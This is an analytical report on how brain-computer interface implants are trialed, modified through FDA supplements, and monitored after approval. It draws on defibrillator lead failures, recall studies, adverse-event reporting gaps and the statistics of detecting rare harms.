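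*Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* (2026), by Jha, Liu and two colleagues, calls for larger trials that compare implants with the equipment people use now. Jha is a neurosurgeon at a BCI company. The paper suggests comparing implants with eye-tracking systems and switch scanning, in which a person selects from options as a computer highlights them in turn. This seems right for many patients. Someone with ALS who can still move their eyes can communicate without an implant. If an eye tracker lets them write nearly as fast as an implant would, brain surgery is hard to justify, however well the implant performs on its own.

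Such a trial would be difficult to run. Participants would know which system they had, and many people might decline to take part if they could be randomly assigned to either brain surgery or an eye tracker. ALS also gets worse over time, so a person who communicates well with their eyes at the start may be unable to do so a year later. A more practical design would give everyone with an implant a good eye tracker too, and have them use each on alternate days. This would show whether the implant adds anything for the same person at the same stage of the disease, though it would not measure the risks of surgery against a group without implants.

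A comparison is only useful if researchers measure the right outcomes. In another review that Tu cites, only 17.9% of 112 studies of BCIs for movement assessed clinical outcomes. Many engineering studies report how fast or accurately a system decodes signals. A useful implant must decode signals well, but that is not enough. A system might reach 97% word accuracy in a quiet room with a technician nearby, yet go unused at home because it takes an hour to set up.

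Jha and colleagues propose measuring speed and accuracy in natural conversation, hours of daily use, the burden on caregivers and quality of life. They also want trials to record how long the signals last and how often people need another operation. BCI researchers have no agreed equivalent of the standard rating scale that helped Parkinson's researchers compare deep brain stimulation with medication. One score may not suit both a robotic arm and a speech implant, but companies making speech implants have little reason to each invent their own test.

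An implant's benefits can fade over time. Tu describes a woman in Utrecht, the Netherlands, who used an implant at home for almost seven years and relied on it for more than three years as her only way to start a conversation. Her use declined after about the sixth year, and she eventually lost reliable control of the implant, although nobody found a technical fault. A one-year trial would have correctly recorded her case as a success but missed this later decline.

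### Who reviews the evidence

When evidence is this thin, much depends on the judgment of the people who assess it. In February 2025, Reuters reported that mass firings of federal employees had included about 20 people in the FDA office that handles neurological devices, several of whom had worked on Neuralink. Elon Musk, who owns the company, was then leading the government's cost-cutting effort, which created a conflict of interest. Reuters's sources did not believe those employees were fired because of their work on Neuralink.

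About a week later, Reuters reported that the FDA had asked some of the fired staff to return, including some who reviewed Neuralink. In April, the health department set out to cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, a larger round than the first. The department said this would not affect medical device reviewers. But reviewers depend on colleagues who manage their records, policy and meetings, so the cuts could still affect reviews.

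There is no good public evidence that the cuts lowered the standard for brain implants. The FDA has since authorized LINK, so the office can still make major decisions, but an authorization does not show how thoroughly reviewers examined the application. Losing even a few specialists could matter because few people understand both implanted hardware and machine learning.

Wilkins and colleagues write that ethics boards see so few studies of brain-computer interfaces that they often have to learn the subject again each time. Boards can hire outside experts, but few neurologists or neurosurgeons have experience with these implants, and most boards have no cybersecurity expert.

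### When the decoder changes during a trial

Federal rules for investigational devices let a maker change its decoder during a trial without prior approval if the change responds to information gathered in the study and does not significantly alter the design or basic principles of operation. The maker must notify the FDA within five working days. Larger changes need approval first. The rule makes sense for strengthening a loose connector, but it is less clear whether a new version of a neural network has a different "basic principle of operation".

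Suppose participants in a one-year trial use a decoder with 80% accuracy for nine months, then a new one with 95% accuracy for three. The average over the year is about 84%, which is not the accuracy of either decoder. If the maker sells the new decoder, it has a year of evidence that the electrodes work, but only three months of evidence that the decoder stays accurate.

It is better to distinguish routine recalibration from a new design than to forbid all changes. A ban would not solve the problem, because of neural drift, and it would be hard on participants with a progressive disease, who might spend much of their remaining time with software that the company knows how to improve. The maker can set the recalibration method before the trial, including what data it uses, how often it runs and when it should stop. The trial then tests the method together with the decoder. If the maker introduces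 a new design, it should report the results for each version separately. Tu recommends recording the software version whenever something changes or goes wrong, which would at least make separate reporting possible.

Who recalibrates the implant also matters. If company engineers visit every week during the trial, the results show how well the implant works with that support. A customer who has to manage with a caregiver and a help line may get much worse performance from identical hardware and software.

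Developers can test a new decoder by running it on brain signals recorded earlier. This is quick and puts nobody at risk, but it leaves out the user's response. A person who sees a cursor drifting left will try to correct it, which changes the next signals. Such tests are useful for rejecting bad decoders but less reliable for predicting how well a good one will work in someone's home.

How much of the earlier evidence still applies after a software change also depends on the type of implant. If an implant only records, most of the evidence about surgery, infection and electrode damage remains valid. If it stimulates, new software can change how much current reaches the brain, so the earlier safety results may no longer apply. Tu describes a study of five people who received more than 170 million pulses to the cortex over a combined 27 years with implants. The researchers recorded 53 sensations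 that continued after the stimulation stopped, none of them painful and most lasting less than ten seconds. They stimulated in intermittent sessions, with preset limits and close monitoring. The results are reassuring about stimulation within those limits, but they don't establish that it would be safe for software to stimulate continuously or choose stronger pulses.

A company that has a better decoder by the end of its pivotal trial can delay its application to collect more evidence. Alternatively, it can seek approval for the version it tested and apply to change the approved implant later through a PMA supplement.

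## How approved implants are changed without new trials

FDA approval covers a particular design. The FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments* explains that a maker must submit a PMA supplement before making any change that affects the device's safety or effectiveness. Such changes can include a new use, different labeling, another factory, or altered components or circuits. The maker can make other changes without a supplement and mention them in an annual report. The most trivial changes need only a note in the company's own files.

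A supplement only has to contain the information that supports the change. This saves a great deal of work, but it means reviewers mostly look at the change and not at the whole device.

Implants still in trials follow the looser rule, which allows modest design changes with a five-day notice. *Supplemental applications*, a section of the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires a company using this notice to have credible evidence, such as bench tests or trial results. The company can also act without prior approval in an emergency that threatens a participant, and it can report minor changes to study paperwork in its annual report. Once the FDA approves the implant, the five-day notice is no longer available, so a company used to revising its decoder quickly has to start filing supplements.

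### The types of supplement

The main routes differ in how much evidence they require and in whether the maker has to wait for an answer.

| Route | Typical change | Usual evidence | When the change can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel-track supplement | New use, or significant change in design or performance | Substantial new clinical data | After a full review, sometimes with an outside panel |
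| 180-day supplement | Significant change in components, materials, design, software or labeling | Bench or animal tests, occasionally a small study in patients | After FDA approval |
| Real-time supplement | Minor change in design, software, sterilization or labeling | Tests by an accepted method, usually within one scientific field | After FDA approval, following a joint review with the maker |
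| Special supplement | Stronger warnings, clearer safety instructions or extra quality checks | Explanation of how the change improves safety | Before approval, once the FDA confirms that the change qualifies |
| 30-day notice | New manufacturing method | Description of the change and a summary of supporting data | 30 days after the FDA receives the notice, unless it objects |

Only panel-track supplements generally include new clinical data. For a 180-day supplement, the FDA usually assumes that the original trial still applies to the modified device. The FDA's guidance *Modifications to Devices Subject to Premarket Approval (PMA)* (2008) treats a modified device as a new device requiring its own PMA if the maker needs both new laboratory tests and new clinical data.

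Some of the guidance's examples are surprising. When a company added a steroid to the tip of a pacemaker lead to reduce inflammation, the FDA wanted a new PMA. When another company converted a heart pump from air to electric power, a 180-day supplement was enough, with bench tests and a small confirmatory study. Manufacturers had asked the FDA for a flowchart and a definition of "significant change", but it declined to provide either, saying that Class III devices vary too much.

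The rules leave considerable room for judgment. Maisel, then director of the Medical Device Safety Institute in Boston, complained in an interview carried by BioWorld that they mention design changes under both panel-track and 180-day supplements. He said the FDA "almost always" chose the 180-day route, which usually needs no clinical data.

In one of the FDA's software examples, the maker of a microwave device for treating an enlarged prostate replaced the computer's motherboard, operating system and screen software. It did this through a 180-day supplement, without clinical data, because the treatment algorithm stayed the same. This is a poor precedent for a BCI, where the algorithm is often what the maker wants to change.

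### Fifty supplements for every approval

Makers have used these rules to change pacemakers and defibrillators for decades. In *FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices*, Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014) reviewed the FDA's records on heart rhythm implants from 1979 to 2012. They found 77 original approvals and 5,829 supplements, with a median of 50 supplements per original. A typical original approval stayed in use for 15 years while the maker kept adding supplements.

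Many of these supplements concerned manufacturing, but 37% changed the design, which works out at about 28 design changes for each original approval. Rome and colleagues also looked at 180-day supplements, which are meant for significant changes, and found that 15 of 64 from 2010 to 2012 (23%) included new clinical data.

By the time of the study, supplements had become the normal way to launch a new model. The German drug bulletin Der Arzneimittelbrief highlighted the study's finding that every defibrillator and defibrillator lead then sold by the five large makers was officially a supplement to an earlier product. Some had new technology and new names, and a patient could reasonably have assumed that a newly named model had been through its own trial.

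### Do more supplements mean more recalls?

In *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023) tested whether these changes are associated with safety problems. They followed 373 devices of all kinds that the FDA approved from 2008 to 2019, and the 10,776 supplements it approved for them by the end of 2021. Makers recalled 97 of the devices at least once. Each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of any recall and a 32% higher risk of the most serious kind.

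The 28% figure does not correspond exactly to one more supplement a year, because the statistical model used the square root of each device's running total of supplements.

Confounding is a bigger problem. Dubin and colleagues acknowledge that a heavily used device may have both more changes and more recalls. Complexity could have the same effect, since each additional part can be improved or can fail. Cause and effect could also be reversed, because a maker that discovers a fault often has to file a supplement to fix it. Some supplements don't change the device at all, such as the 465 in this study that dealt with plans for studies after approval. The FDA may be more likely to demand those studies when it is already worried about a device.

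Two-thirds of the supplements were 30-day notices about manufacturing, and only 1.2% were panel-track. Of the 1,635 supplements that changed a device's design or components, 61% went through the real-time route for minor changes. Yet device design was the most common cause of recalls, and it accounted for more than half of the most serious ones. The public data do not show whether the faults came from changes that only looked minor or from the original designs. For example, the maker of the HeartMate II heart pump recalled it in 2012 because a connecting part was coming loose. The FDA had approved a change to that part in 2010, but the recall record does not mention it.

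The study therefore gives good reason to watch frequently changed devices more closely, but it is weak evidence that the changes cause the recalls. It included 17 neurological devices, which had a median of 19 supplements, so heart implants are not the only ones modified often.

### Sprint Fidelis and Riata

A defibrillator lead is a thin wire that runs from an implanted defibrillator into the heart. It senses the heart's rhythm and delivers a shock if the rhythm becomes dangerous. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis lead and St. Jude Medical's Riata lead reached patients through supplements to devices that the FDA had first approved in the mid-1990s. According to Dubin and colleagues, the FDA approved the Fidelis through a 180-day supplement and the Riata through a real-time supplement, the route for minor changes. Healio's *Many cardiac implantable device models approved without new clinical data*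 (2014) notes that neither supplement required clinical data.

Medtronic began making the Fidelis lead in September 2004. The wires inside it could fracture, mostly near the tip or the point where surgeons anchored it. A fracture could make the defibrillator mistake electrical noise for a dangerous rhythm and shock the patient repeatedly. It could also stop the device from delivering a shock the patient needed.

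Medtronic first reported problems with the lead to the FDA in March 2007, according to Patient Care Online, and stopped selling it that October. By then doctors had implanted about 268,000 worldwide, including 172,000 in the United States, according to the FDA's notice to patients. Medtronic's letter to doctors, *Urgent Medical Device Information* (2007), reported 665 confirmed fractures and five deaths to which a fracture may have contributed. Medtronic advised against precautionary removal of working leads because published rates of major complications from removal ranged from 1.4% to 7.3%.

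The fault took about three years to establish because the early difference was small. After 30 months, 97.7% of Fidelis leads were still working, compared with 99.1% of an older Medtronic lead. Even with monitoring data from about 25,000 patients, Medtronic had not yet found a statistically significant difference. If those percentages were the true rates, a trial would have needed to follow roughly 1,250 people with each lead for 30 months to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

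The Riata's silicone insulation, by contrast, wore away early, and the wires inside could work their way out through it. The FDA's *Premature Insulation Failure in Recalled Riata Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator (ICD) Leads* says reports of these failures began to increase about four years after implantation. St. Jude distributed more than 227,000 of the leads, and about 79,000 were still in American patients in 2011.

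Doctors first saw the protruding wires on moving X-ray images in 2008, according to a blog from the medical journal NEJM (2012). St. Jude wrote to doctors about the problem in December 2010, around the time it stopped selling the leads, and recalled them in November 2011.

During that time the official figures were far too low. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical education publisher, reports that as of April 2011 the company put the rate of protruding wires at 0.094%. When doctors in Northern Ireland X-rayed 165 patients, they found breached insulation in 15%, about 160 times the company's rate. In a July 2013 letter, St. Jude Medical (2013) gave rates of about 25% for the original Riata and 10% for a thinner version. The wires have their own coating, so a damaged lead often keeps working and the patient has nothing to report. A maker that relies on complaints and returned leads will miss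 most damage of this kind.

A lead can be visibly damaged without failing electrically, however. The review *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads* cites a study of 4,358 Riata leads, followed for a median of five years, in which 5.2% of the original version and 3.3% of the thinner version failed electrically. It describes such rates as in line with the past record of defibrillator leads. The Riata was a bad design that regulators and doctors were slow to understand, but the X-ray figures on their own overstate how many patients lost protection.

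### The defence of supplements

The best argument for supplements is that patients need faults fixed quickly. In one example from the FDA's 2008 guidance, the maker of a heart pump altered a circuit to correct a battery failure, and the agency accepted bench tests in a real-time supplement. A trial would have left people depending on the faulty battery for longer and would probably have shown less than the bench tests. Rome and colleagues accept this point and add that laboratory or animal data can sometimes be better than clinical data for judging a change to a heart implant.

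Supplements also let makers improve a design in small steps. In 2006 the FDA approved a version of the Riata with thicker insulation and a tougher coating. Tsurugi, Koyama and colleagues (2021) report in *Defibrillation failure with an electrical short circuit caused by internal insulation breach* that wires protruded in fewer than 1% of the newer leads, compared with 19% to 28% of the older ones. But they also describe a newer lead whose inner insulation had failed, and St. Jude kept selling the older design until late 2010.

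The two leads only partly support the common criticism that the FDA should demand more clinical data before it approves a change. A trial of a few hundred people lasting a year would probably have missed both faults, since the Fidelis differed only slightly from its predecessor in the early years and the Riata usually took about four years to fail. Full trials before an original approval are not a reliable safeguard either. In *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices*, Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026) studied 193 devices that came through the PMA route. They found that most features of a device, its main trial and its review had no significant link with later recalls, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*.

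Following patients after approval is a better way to catch faults that take years to appear. Since 2008 the FDA has required makers of new or substantially modified defibrillator leads to follow at least 1,000 patients for five years. Neither the Fidelis nor the Riata lead had such a study when it went on sale.

But a follow-up study of one new model does not address how small changes accumulate. The American College of Cardiology's *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (2014) infers from the ratio of 50 supplements to one original that the devices in use may be very different from those that went through trials. Rome and colleagues suggest that an expert panel could review each active PMA every five to seven years and decide how far the old clinical data still apply. This seems sensible because it would make someone look at the whole device again.

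### Many small changes to software

Changes are more likely to accumulate in software, because a company can write a new version in weeks and send it to implants already in use. The FDA defines 180-day supplements to cover significant software changes and real-time supplements to cover minor ones. A maker could therefore rebuild a decoder piece by piece without new clinical data, as long as each change looked small enough.

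Suppose a speech BCI has 95% word accuracy in its pivotal trial, and the maker may release any update that is no more than one percentage point less accurate than the previous version. After ten updates, accuracy could fall to 85%, tripling the number of wrong words, even though every update passed. A maker can prevent this by comparing each new version with the one in the trial as well as the previous one.

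Changes can also interact. One update might make the decoder quicker to recognize that the user is trying to speak, and a later one might let its language model fill in more of the missing words. Each could work well in its own tests, but together they might turn stray brain activity into a fluent sentence when the user was not trying to say anything. The maker therefore has to test the complete system, preferably with people using it at home.

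The record of older devices is somewhat reassuring about software. Dubin and colleagues found that software design caused 21 of 193 recalls but only two of the 43 most serious ones. However, their sample ranged from heart valves to laboratory tests, and many of those products depend on software far less than a BCI does.

A review every five to seven years would be too slow for a decoder that changes several times a year. A better rule would require a new test of the whole system once the software differs by a set amount from the version in the trial. Such a test matters even more if the FDA has authorized a list of changes in advance, since it may not review each one as it happens.

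Unlike a lead, a bad version of software can be replaced without surgery. But a bad update can reach every user within days, whereas doctors implanted the Fidelis lead one patient at a time over three years. If the maker goes back to an earlier version, it may have to recalibrate it, because neural drift can mean that the decoder that worked in the trial no longer fits the user's brain signals.

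## How regulators watch implants after approval

When a maker sends out a faulty update, the FDA may not hear about it for weeks, because American monitoring relies mainly on individual reports. Someone has to notice a problem, and the maker then has to decide whether the law requires it to tell the FDA.

### From a phone call to a recall

Suppose a man with ALS uses an approved speech BCI at home, and after an update it starts producing fluent sentences he did not intend. His wife phones the maker's help line. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* defines a complaint as any written, electronic or oral communication alleging a deficiency in a product's quality, reliability, safety or performance, so her call is a complaint and the maker has to evaluate it.

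She can also report the problem to the FDA herself, but she does not have to. Hospitals and nursing homes must tell the FDA and the maker about a device-related death, and tell the maker about a serious injury, within 10 working days. They do not have to report malfunctions, and the rule does not cover doctors' offices. So the maker is usually the only one required to tell the FDA when a decoder stops working properly.

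The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and it counts every claim in the labeling as a specification. If the label promises 95% word accuracy and the man gets 70%, his implant has malfunctioned. But the maker only has to report a malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. A serious injury must be life-threatening or permanent, or need treatment to prevent permanent harm. A wrong answer to a nurse's question about medication might meet this test, but a garbled message to a friend would not. A month of declining accuracy or a passing change in mood probably would not either. The company can therefore legally keep many decoder problems in its own files.

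If the maker must report an event, it has 30 calendar days from when any of its employees becomes aware of it. The limit drops to five working days if the event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The maker must also investigate the cause.

The FDA posts a redacted version of the report in MAUDE, its public database of device malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and its staff look for patterns. FDA officials say they receive and review 2 to 4 million reports a year, according to *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The FDA is replacing MAUDE with a single database for all the products it regulates. It plans to move device reports to the new system on July 27, 2026, according to its *eMDR System Enhancements*. Reports should appear there in real time, but makers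 will still submit them in the current format.

The maker of the speech BCI would probably send out corrected software. If the correction is meant to reduce a health risk, it counts as a recall, and the maker must tell the FDA within 10 working days. The FDA then assigns the recall a class. Class I means there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. Class II means that any harm is likely to be temporary or reversible, or that serious harm is a remote possibility. Class III means that harm is unlikely. Device classes are numbered in the opposite order, with Class III the highest risk, so a Class III implant can have a Class I recall.

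In fiscal year 2024, the FDA took an average of 32 business days to classify the most serious recalls. Patients can sometimes be warned sooner because the agency began issuing "early alerts" about some potentially high-risk recalls in November 2024 and has since expanded them, according to 24x7's *GAO Report Finds FDA Struggles to Meet Medical Device Recall Termination Goals*.

The FDA can order a recall, but it has not done so since 1992, because makers nearly always act first. When a maker starts a recall, the FDA can recommend changes to the maker's plan but cannot impose them. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they often lack the staff to review makers' progress reports or check in person that a recall has worked.

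When a device learns, it is harder to tell when a correction has been made. The reporting rule excludes "routine maintenance or servicing" from its definition of remedial action. If the man's decoder recalibrates overnight and the strange sentences stop, the maker could call this maintenance, even though the recalibration may have removed a hazard. The FDA could reasonably ask makers to agree in advance which recalibrations count as corrections.

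### Late, missing and uncountable reports

Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, examined 4.4 million reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% within 30 days and about 14% late, and most of the late reports took more than six months. The rest had missing or invalid dates, so nobody can determine whether they were late. These undatable reports make up more than half of the over 1.2 million that BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes as not submitted on time.

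Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on Class III devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on Class I devices. This is worrying for implants, but three manufacturers accounted for more than half of all late reports, so the average may not reflect how a typical company reports.

Some reports arrive late, and nobody knows how many never arrive. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* cites figures for MAUDE in which health care facilities supplied about 0.5% of reports and voluntary reporters about 0.7%. The FDA therefore receives almost all reports through the company whose product is in question. The low share from facilities does not prove that hospitals hide problems, since they send many of their reports to the manufacturer. But manufacturers do not always pass on what they receive. ProPublica reported that Philips received thousands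 of complaints about its breathing machines before recalling the machines, and did not pass the complaints on to the FDA.

Even a complete set of reports would not give a rate of harm, because MAUDE does not record how many people have a device. *An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility* counted 1,016 adverse events involving a magnetic rod that surgeons implant in children with curved spines. The manufacturer did not provide the number of recipients, so the researchers took a 2019 figure of 3,000 patients, guessed that another 3,000 had received the rod since then, and estimated about one event for every six children. If the true total were 10,000, the rate would be about one in ten. Rates should be easier to calculate for BCIs, since their makers will know exactly how many implants are in use and could publish the number.

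Reports on AI devices are worse than most. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports in MAUDE for 823 AI devices cleared through 510(k). Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of them. The event date was missing from 32% of the reports, compared with 22% for devices in general, and none gave the location. Neither of the two recorded deaths had a reported connection with the device. Babic and colleagues argue that the category "malfunction" does not suit a model that gets worse because its inputs have changed, as a decoder does when neural signals drift.

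Recalls of AI devices often come without public warning signs. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for earlier signals on 903 AI devices, 43 of which had been recalled. For 22 of the 43, they found neither a MAUDE report nor a European safety notice, though they searched by manufacturer and device name and may have missed some reports. Only six of the 903 devices were implants, too few to say whether implants do better.

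### Studies, registries and identifiers

The FDA can collect evidence without relying on complaints. It can require a post-approval study as a condition of premarket approval, often to follow the original trial participants for longer or to enroll new ones. It can also order surveillance studies of devices already on sale, including most implants meant to stay in the body for more than a year. These are called 522 studies, after the section of the law that authorizes them.

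Many of these studies run late. *Study: Some breakthrough-designated devices have limited evidence supporting safety, effectiveness* (Craven, 2025) describes research on 75 devices in the FDA's Breakthrough Devices Program, which speeds up development and review of promising products. The FDA required 46 studies after authorization, and 19 of them (41%) were delayed. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites research in which only a third of FDA-mandated studies had been completed and published within eight to ten years. Counting only published studies is a stricter standard, because a company may finish a study and give the FDA the results without publishing them.

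In a smaller sample, *Medical Devices Applying for Outpatient Medicare Supplemental Payments* found that five of ten required studies were complete by September 2024, after a median of 36 months. A BCI's decoder might go through several versions during a study of that length, even one finished on schedule. The FDA's public list of ordered studies already includes a delayed study of iLet, software that sets insulin doses.

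A registry collects the same information about everyone who receives a certain kind of device, usually across many hospitals and sometimes across several makers' devices. Because it includes people who have had no problems, it provides the denominator that MAUDE lacks. The FDA accepts registries as the basis for some post-approval studies, and its list of those studies includes several on heart valves. A shared registry would be especially useful for BCIs, since each company will have few users at first.

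Under device tracking, the FDA can order the maker of an implant to keep records that would let the company find each patient quickly in a recall. These records don't show how well the implants work.

The unique device identifier is a code on the label or packaging. A fixed part identifies the maker and the model or version, and a second part can give the serial number, batch or date of manufacture. Hospitals and insurers do not always record the code. If they did, researchers could link a specific implant to later operations or hospital stays. *Higher recall risk for PMA-approved devices with supplements, study suggests* (Schmitt, 2023) reports that a proposal to add the code to Medicare claim forms was still awaiting endorsement. The code is of limited use for a learning device, because refitting one user's decoder does not give the implant a new label.

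### The European approach

The EU requires makers to report faster and more regularly. Under its device regulation, they must report a serious threat to public health within two days, a death within 10 days and most other serious incidents within 15 days. Makers of Class III implants must also keep collecting clinical data after approval (post-market clinical follow-up) and update a periodic safety report at least once a year. The report must include sales and an estimate of how many people use the device, and a notified body reviews it.

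The regulation also deals with gradual decline better than the American rules do. A maker must report a statistically significant rise in non-serious incidents if it could worsen the balance between the device's benefits and risks. A steady increase in wrong words could qualify, even if no single wrong word hurt anyone.

When a maker corrects or withdraws a product, it sends users a field safety notice, which national regulators publish. Ren and colleagues had to gather these notices from regulators' websites in 18 countries, including Switzerland and the UK. They found 686 for the AI devices they studied, or 179 after removing duplicates. Periodic safety reports go to notified bodies and regulators, not the public, so outsiders can check the American system's failures more easily than the European one's. Europe has better written rules, but there is much less evidence on whether makers follow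 them.

### How many patients it takes to see a rare harm

Even perfect reporting is unlikely to reveal a rare harm if few people have the implant. Suppose 30 people receive a BCI, roughly the number with Neuralink's implant, and none of them has a stroke. If the true risk of stroke is *p*, the chance of seeing no strokes is (1 − *p*)³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 10%, so the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk is about 10%. The result is therefore compatible with a risk of nearly 10%, which most patients would consider very high. When no strokes occur, dividing three by the number of patients gives roughly the same limit.

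By the same arithmetic, a study needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 people. The FDA's minimum of 1,000 patients for studies of new defibrillator leads would give a 63% chance. A single case is rarely enough to show that the implant caused the harm.

These calculations assume that everyone has the same device. Suppose 3,000 people have identical hardware, but the maker has released ten versions of the decoder and each version has 300 users. The sample is still 3,000 for a harm caused by the electrodes, but only 300 for a harm caused by a single version of the decoder. If none of those 300 people is harmed, the upper limit on the risk is 1% instead of 0.1%, and the chance of seeing even one case of a 1-in-1,000 harm falls to 26%.

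With a learning device, each user may have a unique decoder, so the sample for that decoder is one person. If that person comes to no harm, the upper limit on the risk is still 95%, so regulators learn almost nothing about the decoder's safety.

Decoders differ between patients but still have a lot in common. They may start from the same base model and use the same recalibration method, and a regulator can study these shared parts by pooling data across patients. If the recalibration method sometimes produces a dangerous decoder, data from 3,000 users can reveal the flaw.

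Common errors are also much easier to measure than rare harms. If a user reads out 1,000 prompted words and the decoder gets 5% wrong, the true error rate is probably within about 1.4 percentage points of that, assuming the errors are independent. A maker can therefore measure each person's accuracy quite precisely, however unusual their decoder is, but it cannot measure each person's risk of a seizure or stroke this way because those events may happen once or never.

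### What a report on a learning implant should record

Pooling reports only works if they show what the patients had in common. The required fields in the 2021 edition of the reporting rule include the device's brand, model and serial number, the dates it was implanted and removed, and whether the maker got it back for testing. No required field is specifically for the software version, recent updates or the quality of the recorded signal. The FDA has since added several fields to its electronic form, including one for related reports, but its list of changes doesn't mention a field for any of these three.

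A maker can put such details in the free-text description, and may have to look for them as part of its duty to investigate. But free text is hard to compare across thousands of reports. *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction to the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring* (Boldrick and Fitzgerald, 2026) notes that only a fraction of the fields in a MAUDE record are searchable and that one search returns at most 500 records.

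Suppose two people report that their implants produced the wrong words. One has failing electrodes, and the other received a bad update the day before. The current form might record both problems only as incorrect output. A useful report would include the version of the base model, the date of the last recalibration and the data it used, how many electrodes had a usable signal at the time, and whether sentence completion was on. Without that last detail, nobody can tell a decoding error from a bad suggestion. A report on a closed-loop stimulator would also need the stimulation settings.

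The maker would also have to save each version of the decoder, together with a short stretch of the signals it received, so that an investigator could reproduce a dangerous error. A surgeon can remove a fractured lead and send it back for examination years later, but recalibration may overwrite a decoder within a day of the error. The recordings are private, so they belong in secure files that the FDA can inspect, not in a public database.

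A BCI maker could monitor performance continuously, with users' consent, instead of waiting for complaints. How far the FDA can require this is not settled. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress told the agency to assess whether it needs new legal powers to oversee AI devices' performance once they are in use.

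## What has gone wrong with implants, and how often

About a quarter of the high-risk devices that Dubin and colleagues followed were recalled at least once, but a recall can be for anything from a fatal defect to a misprinted label. The record of which parts have failed in other implants, and how often, is a better guide to what may happen to brain implants.

### Heart implants

*Recalls of Cardiac Implants in the Last Decade* (Zhang, Kriza and colleagues, 2015) analyzed 103 recalls for technical faults, drawn from reports by 11 regulators for 2004 to 2014. Battery problems accounted for 33.0% of these recalls, incorrect delivery of therapy for 31.1% and software for 15.5%. Half of the 42 defibrillator recalls involved the battery, while software was the most common cause of pacemaker recalls (five of 15).

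These percentages are shares of recalls, not of patients, so a recall of about 1,800 implanted defibrillators counts the same as the recall of 268,000 Sprint Fidelis leads. Only five of the 103 reports mentioned deaths or serious injuries.

Counting notices can also exaggerate the number of separate problems. Ren, Baruffini and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical significance of field safety notices concerning implantable pacemakers and defibrillators*, found 956 notices from 20 countries for 2014 to 2024, but only 121 remained after they removed duplicates. Electrical faults were the most common type, at 26%. Software faults were easy to miss, because 40% of the notices were updates to earlier ones and had the code "no apparent event". When the researchers looked up the original problems behind these updates, 31% were software faults and another 31% were electrical.

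### Brain stimulators

There is less evidence on brain stimulators. *Characterizing Complications of Deep Brain Stimulation Devices* (Bennett, MacGuire and colleagues, 2021) reviewed ten years of MAUDE reports because nobody had yet organized the adverse events systematically, but such reports cannot show how often the devices fail.

Recent recalls at least show the range of problems. In April 2024 Boston Scientific recalled 14,977 Vercise Genus stimulators because of a fault that could occur during charging, according to RecallCheck's *Vercise Genus Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) Implantable Pulse Generator IPG* (2024). In October 2025 Abbott recalled 722 Liberta stimulators that could lose contact with the controllers that patients and doctors use, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Abbott Liberta* (2025). In May 2026 Medtronic recalled adaptor kits because some had the wrong use-by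 date, according to ItsRecalled's *Medtronic Neuromodulation recalls Medtronic 2x4 Pocket Adaptor Kit for Deep Brain Stimulation* (2026). The FDA put all three recalls in Class II, the middle category, so the class alone does not distinguish a labeling error from a fault that leaves patients and doctors unable to adjust a stimulator.

A recall rate would mean very little for responsive stimulators, because there are so few products. The best known is NeuroPace's RNS System for epilepsy. According to Innolitics' *NEUROPACE RNS SYSTEM*, it monitors the brain's electrical activity, detects abnormal patterns with programmable tools and delivers pulses to interrupt a seizure. If a doctor sets the detector badly, the device may miss seizures or stimulate needlessly even though every part works as designed, and that failure might never lead to a recall.

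### Wires, batteries and moisture

Leads often fail because the body keeps bending them. *Overcoming failure* (Dalrymple, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that fractures are common in people with dystonia, whose muscles contract involuntarily. Damaged insulation lets current leak out, so less reaches the target and some may stimulate the wrong tissue. Among heart leads, the Fidelis fractured and the Riata lost its insulation. In a comparable brain case, Medtronic recalled 86,851 extension kits for deep brain stimulators in 2015. It had received reports of high impedance, meaning unusually high resistance to the current, and sent out information on how to handle the extensions during surgery (RecallCheck, *Medtronic DBS Extension Kit for Deep Brain Stimulation*, 2015).

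A battery can run down early because of a fault in another component. In 2013 a manufacturer recalled about 264,000 heart devices because a capacitor could degrade and drain the battery. Zhang and colleagues report that the fault affected about 0.67% of the 38,500 devices made before December 2009 but only 0.0093% of the rest. The average across the recall, about 0.1%, therefore understated the risk to patients with older devices. Batteries may be a bigger problem for BCIs, which send out far more data than pacemakers. Dalrymple and colleagues note that wireless communication uses the largest share of an implant's power.

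Cochlear implants stimulate the auditory nerve to give deaf people a sense of sound. In February 2020, Advanced Bionics (2020) announced a recall of the original version of its HiRes Ultra cochlear implants because fluid could get into the electrode. Some users' hearing had deteriorated, and in a few cases stimulation had been interrupted. The seal around the electronics was intact, so a test of the seal alone would not have revealed the fault.

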